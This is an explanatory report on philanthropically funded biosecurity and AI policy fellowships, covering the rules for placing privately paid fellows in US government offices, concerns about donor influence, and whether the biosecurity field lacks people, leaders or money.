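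Agencies that lost specialists in the federal staff cuts of 2025 and 2026 have more use for fellows whose salaries somebody else pays, but they may have fewer permanent jobs to offer those fellows afterwards and fewer experienced staff to teach them. Horizon still reported in 2026 that nearly all its fellows found hosts, but that figure includes AI fellows and placements at think tanks, so biosecurity placements in government could have become much scarcer without greatly changing it.

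Open Philanthropy also funded a smaller programme that dealt only with health. In May 2023 it gave the Center for Health Security $381,220 for Health Security Scholars, early-career professionals whom the Center pays to work on health security policy. A second grant in 2024, which Open Philanthropy described as following the first, was for $86,981. Open Philanthropy did not say who the scholars were, how many there were or which offices hosted them under either grant. The money would have paid for two or three places at the 2022 fellowship's average cost, though the scholars may have cost much less.

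### How a private salary reaches a public office

A think tank needs no special legal authority to host a fellow. Open Philanthropy could pay the fellow, the host or both.

Executive agencies can borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* allows them to take employees from state and local governments, universities and certain non-profits. A non-profit can qualify if the agency certifies that one of its main functions is to provide governments with services such as research, advice or education. The employee must have held a career position with their employer for at least 90 days. The parties sign a written agreement for up to two years, which they can extend by another two.

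Someone living on a scholarship paid directly by Open Philanthropy would not meet these conditions, because the Act requires an employer that lends the fellow out. Working at a think tank could provide both the employer and the 90 days, which may be one reason O'Neil planned to start at one.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, lets the host pay all, some or none of the cost. But OPM's guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, tells agencies not to use the Act to help people change careers and not to offer permanent appointments to the people they borrow. These rules fit poorly with a fellowship that aims to start careers in government. A fellow can presumably compete for a federal job after the assignment ends, but Congress designed the Act for employees who would return to their old jobs. Borrowed employees must also obey federal conflict-of-interest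 law, which bars them from matters in which their own organisation has a financial interest.

The same Act does not appear to let non-profits pay fellows in Congress, although the Washington Examiner wrote that it does. The regulation's definition of a federal agency includes the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but does not name members' offices or congressional committees. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office has little in common with the Library of Congress. Fellows in Congress work under each chamber's own rules.

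The House generally forbids private support for official work, including money and free labour. The House Ethics Manual's *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022) traces the ban to a commission that wanted a "wall" between official and private funds. Fellowships are exempt if they mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. The manual's *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* (2022) bars an office from giving a fellow duties that benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. A pharmaceutical company's scientist may therefore work for the Science Committee while the company pays her salary, but she may not work on a bill that would directly benefit the company.

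The Senate relies more on disclosure. Under the Senate Manual's *Political Fund Activity; Definitions*, outsiders who work full-time for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The supervisor of anyone with outside pay must report who pays and how much when the work starts, every quarter and when it ends. The public can inspect the reports.

These rules don't always work. Tim Stretton, an analyst at the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), told a House committee in *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs* that the House kept no records of its fellows. POGO had also examined 2,014 Senate forms dating back to 1988 and found that about 16% did not name the source of the fellow's pay. Even a complete form can leave out the original donor. In one case, a fellow named the American Association for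 the Advancement of Science as the payer, although the money came from an engineers' association. The form in the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025) asks for the sponsoring organisation, so a supervisor could name Horizon without mentioning Good Ventures.

### Does the money buy influence?

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) repeated the charge that this was a covert way to influence policy. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. The charge was more serious because Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

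Calling the 2022 class "covert" is unfair, because Open Philanthropy had published every fellow's name and host. But a voter who dealt with a fellow in one of those offices could not easily have known that a foundation was paying that fellow.

The Washington Examiner later made a similar argument about limits on exporting advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. One Horizon fellow had worked on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted another fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority in buying such chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. These links show that fellows worked close to decisions that interested their funder's allies, but they don't show that fellows changed any of those decisions, and Banks may have hosted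 a fellow because he already cared about chips.

Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for ideology, and that the host directs each fellow's work. Its fellows had gone to nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. Some had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. Zwetsloot had earlier told The Chronicle that Horizon refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes, and that he had run the project independently from the beginning.

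The early selection rules make that defence less convincing for the first two rounds. In 2021 Open Philanthropy looked for "sufficient alignment" with its longtermist interests and priorities. For the 2023 round, Open Philanthropy (2022) changed this to alignment with its priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks. The alignment requirement did not test support for particular laws, since people who share priorities can disagree about legislation. But, like the scholarship rules, it favoured people who shared the funder's outlook, and it applied to the classes recruited before Politico's report. Horizon's statement that it does not screen for ideology may well be true of later rounds.

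Much of the case against the AI fellows does not apply to the biosecurity fellows. Neither Fortune nor the Washington Examiner accused a biosecurity fellow of shaping a law for a donor, and none of the five biosecurity fellows in 2022 worked in Congress. Critics of the AI fellows mainly worried that companies would gain from weak or badly aimed rules, but Open Philanthropy had no comparable tie to a company that stood to profit from Watney's Covid tests. The two subjects sometimes overlap. For example, a Horizon fellow at the Commerce Department's export control bureau studied whether export controls could reduce risks from AI and biology combined.

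Biosecurity fellows can still extend a donor's influence without any commercial motive. Open Philanthropy wants governments to pay more attention to the worst pandemics and has funded work on screening DNA orders, which new regulations could make compulsory. A fellow who shares those views might advance them without being told to. This is similar to Lentzos's worry about a single donor steering the field, except that the fellow works inside the government.

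The House rule is hard to apply to such a case. If a "benefit" to the sponsor includes progress towards its charitable aims, a biosecurity fellow could hardly work on biosecurity, and the office would lose the expertise it wanted. If it means only financial gain, the rule barely limits a foundation. Stretton has argued that fellowships exist to educate fellows rather than to supply free labour, and that more disclosure would be better than abolishing the fellowships. When POGO ran its own congressional fellowship in 2018 and 2019, it published each stipend, had fellows agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and discussed only employment matters with them.

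## Was the field short of people or of money?

A donor who spends on fellowships and scholarships is betting that more people would raise a field's output more than anything else would. Open Philanthropy's staff have made that bet on biosecurity for ten years, with growing confidence. Their view of which people the field lacked changed over that time, and in the early years they thought it lacked money too.

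### What the funder's staff said, 2016 to 2026

The claim goes back to the first ELBI grant. In *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security — Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative*, the grant's public page from October 2016, Open Philanthropy staff called the field small "both in terms of people and available funding". In the next sentence, they wrote that the small pool of subject-matter experts "will be a rate-limiting factor" in their efforts to expand the field.

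Zabel (2017) gave more weight to money. She told a conference of effective altruists that biosecurity had long lacked funding, that many people had left and that young people found it very hard to get in. Open Philanthropy had also struggled to find people who wanted to work on the largest disasters. She attributed this partly to scarce funding, which led researchers who needed support to study smaller, more common outbreaks so that their work would seem relevant.

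In 2018, Zabel questioned how much of a constraint money was, but she was discussing whether individuals needed grants to enter the field. That is a narrower question than whether the field's organisations had enough to spend.

By January 2022 the emphasis had moved to leaders. Snyder-Beattie and Alley's *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)* listed projects such as better protective suits, an early detection centre and pandemic-proof refuges. They wrote that "executive talent might be the biggest constraint", because other people and resources achieve little without someone to direct them. They also thought the projects could use a lot of money, and that many of the best ones didn't depend on expertise in biology.

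Open Philanthropy did not yet think biosecurity was unusually short of people. In October 2023 it was recruiting for more than 20 posts across its work on catastrophic risks. During its *AMA*, an online question session about the recruitment, someone asked about the ratio of AI safety posts to biosecurity posts. Chris Bakerlee (cwbakerlee) of the biosecurity team answered that the ratio reflected what each team needed at the time and did not mean biosecurity was shorter of talent than AI safety.

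Two years later, in October 2025, a hiring notice for the biosecurity team used much stronger language, describing the area as "severely lacking in talent to execute well". After Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, Abbey wrote in *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, a piece for its capacity-building team, that biosecurity was now probably neglected relative to AI safety. In 2026 Bakerlee said the main bottleneck was commitment, sound judgement and the initiative to get things done.

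The staff did not say outright in any of these statements that biosecurity was short of talent rather than money. That is a fair summary of their view by 2025, but a poor one of their view in 2016 or 2017. The kind of people they thought were missing had also changed, from subject experts to people who could run things. ELBI, which gives specialists more training and contacts, fits the earlier diagnosis better.

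The case for spending on people depends on four premises: money is available for good projects, few people work on the worst cases, more of the right people would raise the field's output, and grants to individuals bring in people who would not otherwise have joined it.

### Is there money for good projects?

The field has far more money available than it used to. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy expected to make well over $500 million in AI and biosecurity grants that year, an increase of more than 60% on 2024. It did not say how much of this was for biosecurity, but its biosecurity team expected to direct $100 million or more in 2026, equal to nearly two-fifths of all the funder had given to the cause by the start of that year. Coefficient Giving was also inviting anyone to submit a proposal through a short form, so a good project had a better chance of support than at any earlier time.

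However, an organisation can't hire with money that a donor only intends to spend. A project leader at SecureBio, one of the field's best-known organisations, described telling a promising software engineer that there was no opening, and that any future one depended on funding and on unsettled questions of strategy. SecureBio later advertised two software engineering posts.

The way the funder works can also make money hard to get. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that his team made very few of its grants by waiting for applications. Its staff usually decided what they wanted to exist and then looked for someone to do it, which takes a lot of staff time. In an earlier recruitment drive, the head of the funder's technical AI safety grants described all its catastrophic-risk teams, including biosecurity, as heavily short of capacity. A shortage of grantmakers can therefore leave applicants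 short of money while they wait months for someone to assess their proposals.

Some of the projects would also be expensive if they succeeded. Snyder-Beattie guessed that stockpiling enough respirators to protect Norway, a country of fewer than six million people, would cost about $50 million. That is half the minimum his team expected to direct in 2026. In 2022 he had estimated that a single refuge would cost $100 million to $300 million. A few capable people can design a respirator and plan its distribution, but buying enough for a large country would require a government or several very rich donors. The field could therefore be short of people now and short of money once the plans are ready.

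It is also doubtful that a field with one dominant donor is well funded, however large the total. A project that Coefficient Giving likes will seldom fail for lack of money, but one it dislikes may have few other funders to turn to, as ELBI had few when the Defense Department withdrew. Lentzos's worry about one donor's priorities shaping research applies too, because people can't show that a neglected line of work is worthwhile if nobody pays them to try it.

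The choice of donors has widened a little. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter of news from the field's organisations, described grants from Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund for pandemic risks, and job openings at Intercept, a new $500 million fund that aims to end respiratory infections. Intercept could add considerably to the field's funding, although its aim only partly overlaps with protection against engineered weapons. Coefficient Giving had also given Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that works on pandemic defences, money to make grants of its own. This usefully adds another judge of proposals, but the money still depends on Coefficient Giving.

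### How many people work on the worst cases?

In 2025 Snyder-Beattie said fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that would cover the worst biological catastrophes. In 2026 Bakerlee counted about 160 people working full-time to reduce existential risk from biology, which he treats in practice as the risk that everyone dies.

The field may not have grown by 60% between the two estimates. Bakerlee included everyone at organisations that focus squarely on these risks, even staff who care more about smaller outbreaks. He left out people who work on biosecurity for only part of their job, and those whose work helps but isn't aimed at these risks. Snyder-Beattie didn't give criteria for his count. He may have left out people Bakerlee would include, such as an operations manager at a specialist non-profit, or he may have been guessing.

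Both numbers are tiny compared with the wider field. ELBI alone has more than 330 alumni, so Bakerlee's count must leave out over half of them, even if everyone it includes is an alumnus. Zabel acknowledged in 2018 that biosecurity as a whole had far more people and money than AI safety. She thought the relevant question was how much of that existing work would help in a global catastrophe. Few people specialize in the worst case, but they have more help than their number suggests, because an official who improves hospital stockpiles or disease surveillance may do a good deal to prepare for it without ever thinking about extinction.

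Staffing on individual projects is better evidence than either total. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie said that the project to supply protective equipment had perhaps three full-time staff and an early detection system had ten to twelve. Nobody worked full-time on how to obtain and distribute glycols, chemicals whose vapour can disable airborne germs, or on improvised air filtration for homes. By the following summer, Coefficient Giving was funding ProEquip, which plans to stockpile equipment for essential workers in the United States, and Blueprint was presenting its research on glycol vapours at scientific conferences. Some of the gaps were starting to close, but a project with three people can stall when one leaves.

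### Many applicants, few leaders

In 2026 an engineering undergraduate asked online whether biosecurity was already saturated. Every relevant LinkedIn listing the student had found showed more than 300 applicants, and the student estimated that at least 50 qualified people were competing for each technical job. Someone asking the same question about laboratory and computational work had heard a similar figure.

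These numbers are weak evidence. LinkedIn's counts include people who apply to everything, the figure of 50 rests on an impression and hearsay, and neither covers policy jobs. But the general picture is believable, since ELBI also turns away roughly nine in ten applicants. A field that was simply short of people should not have so many people applying.

Experience explains part of the difference. One recent entrant complained that organisations want people who can contribute at once and are too busy to train beginners. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied with figures from its job board, which had carried 287 biosecurity posts in 2025. About half were open to people with less than five years' experience, but only around 15% were clearly open to complete beginners. Another reader pointed out that the people hired may have much more experience than the advertisements ask for. At around the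 same time, SecureBio was offering a referral bonus for a bioinformatics engineer with at least two years' professional experience, which it would have had little reason to do if it already had 50 suitable candidates.

Biosecurity could lack people who want to enter, paid posts for them to fill, or people able to lead projects. It can have plenty of entrants and still be short of leaders. Suppose a donor has $20 million a year and wants to fund ten projects at $2 million each. Every project needs one leader and nine other staff. The staff posts attract 900 qualified applicants, none of whom could yet lead a project.

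| Leaders available | Staff posts | Applicants per post | Money unspent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 50 | $16 million |
| 3 | 27 | 33 | $14 million |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | $0 |

With two leaders, applicants see a saturated field and the donor sees one that can't spend all the money available, and both are right. Adding a hundred applicants or $10 million would create no jobs, but one more leader would start a project and create nine. Once there are ten leaders, an eleventh would create no jobs without more money.

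Snyder-Beattie's experience of recruiting resembles the top row. Candidates for senior roles often assume that if they decline, somebody nearly as good will take the job. He said that often "there's no replacement" and that he could think of only one person who could do it. He was trying to fill those jobs at the time, and when the interviewer asked if he might be biased towards his own field, he answered "Possibly." Still, a funder with money to spend has little reason to leave important projects unstaffed if it knows several people who could run them.

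The example makes leadership look like a fixed trait, but people usually learn it by working under someone who already has it. If nine of the 900 applicants could become leaders after a few years in a post, the field probably won't find them with only 18 posts. A shortage of junior jobs now can therefore cause a shortage of leaders later, and paying for some extra junior posts may be worthwhile even when applicants are plentiful.

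The premise that more of the "right" people would raise output is hard to refute, because a funder can blame any failed project on the wrong leader. Bakerlee has offered something closer to a test. He published ten projects with target dates, such as stockpiles of respirators in at least three countries by the end of 2027, and wanted each to have a capable owner by the end of 2026. If the projects that find owners advance and the others don't, the premise will look stronger, though good leaders may also choose the easier projects.

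The premise that the grants brought in people who would not have joined the field anyway also depends on which shortage a grant addresses. Helping a graduate compete with 49 equally good rivals for a job changes who gets it but does little for the field, whereas persuading the only suitable person to start an organisation could change a great deal. Snyder-Beattie's praise for the career grants doesn't show which case was more common, and this premise has the least evidence of the four.

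### Secrecy as a barrier to entry

The field's own caution caused part of the shortage. Specialists worry about information hazards, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for true information that could help someone cause harm, such as a detailed account of how to make a virus more dangerous. In her 2017 talk, Zabel said she wanted recruits who would be comfortable doing a lot of work and then not sharing it widely.

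Zabel also warned that too much caution "makes it really hard to recruit", because outsiders can't tell what the problems are or which of them matter most. In 2018 she described a document she had wanted to show to a talented potential ally. She thought the risk was minimal, but she kept the document to herself because one of her key advisers disagreed. She reasoned that if everyone released whatever they personally judged safe, the field would be only as safe as its least cautious member.

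Some people were apparently more cautious still and discouraged newcomers. When Snyder-Beattie and Alley published their list in 2022, one reader asked why it had taken so long. The reader had heard that the field had too many information hazards to admit many people yet. Another reported that a respected biosecurity specialist had recently worried about new researchers entering, even those other longtermists trusted. Others doubted that secrecy was the main reason. Someone who had started in biosecurity about four years earlier replied that there had not been much good work to offer people then.

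Both explanations probably hold, and they reinforce each other. Secrecy is likely to put off future leaders more than junior staff. A newcomer can join an existing team without knowing every threat, because a supervisor can assign the work, but someone who wants to found an organisation has to understand the problem first.

The funder has since loosened its position. Bakerlee wrote in 2026 that he and others had given too much weight to information hazards. He still discourages people from inventing new ways to kill with pathogens, but he thinks secrecy does more harm now that time is short, and that it protects less because openly available AI models may reveal the same information. Abbey wants to encourage many people to work on masks, clean buildings, detection and rapid medicines because such defences are harder to misuse.

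### The Frontier Biodefense Fellowship

More openness has made broader recruitment possible. When Abbey called for more biosecurity training, Abbey knew of only one organisation devoted entirely to bringing people into the field, the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub in Britain. By July 2026, GCBR Organization Updates listed several fellowships in biosecurity or its overlap with AI, including the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, which Pivotal Research runs with a grant from Coefficient Giving.

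The fellowship, which closed applications on 7 June 2026, focuses on defences that would still work if prevention failed, and it pairs fellows with mentors who already work on them. Its organisers planned for at least 20 fellows. They estimated that fewer than 30 of the roughly 160 specialists Bakerlee counted might work on this kind of defence, so one class could expand that group by two-thirds if every fellow stayed.

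That condition may well not be met, because the fellows will need jobs afterwards, and a class of 20 could easily join the same queue as the engineering student. The organisers seem aware that researchers alone won't fix the problem, since they also sought people good at running operations. Coefficient Giving has separately funded a biosecurity accelerator at Renaissance Philanthropy, and BlueDot Impact is trying out a fellowship meant to find entrepreneurs. If these programmes produce even two or three people who can each build a team, they will shorten the queue more than another 20 well-trained applicants would.
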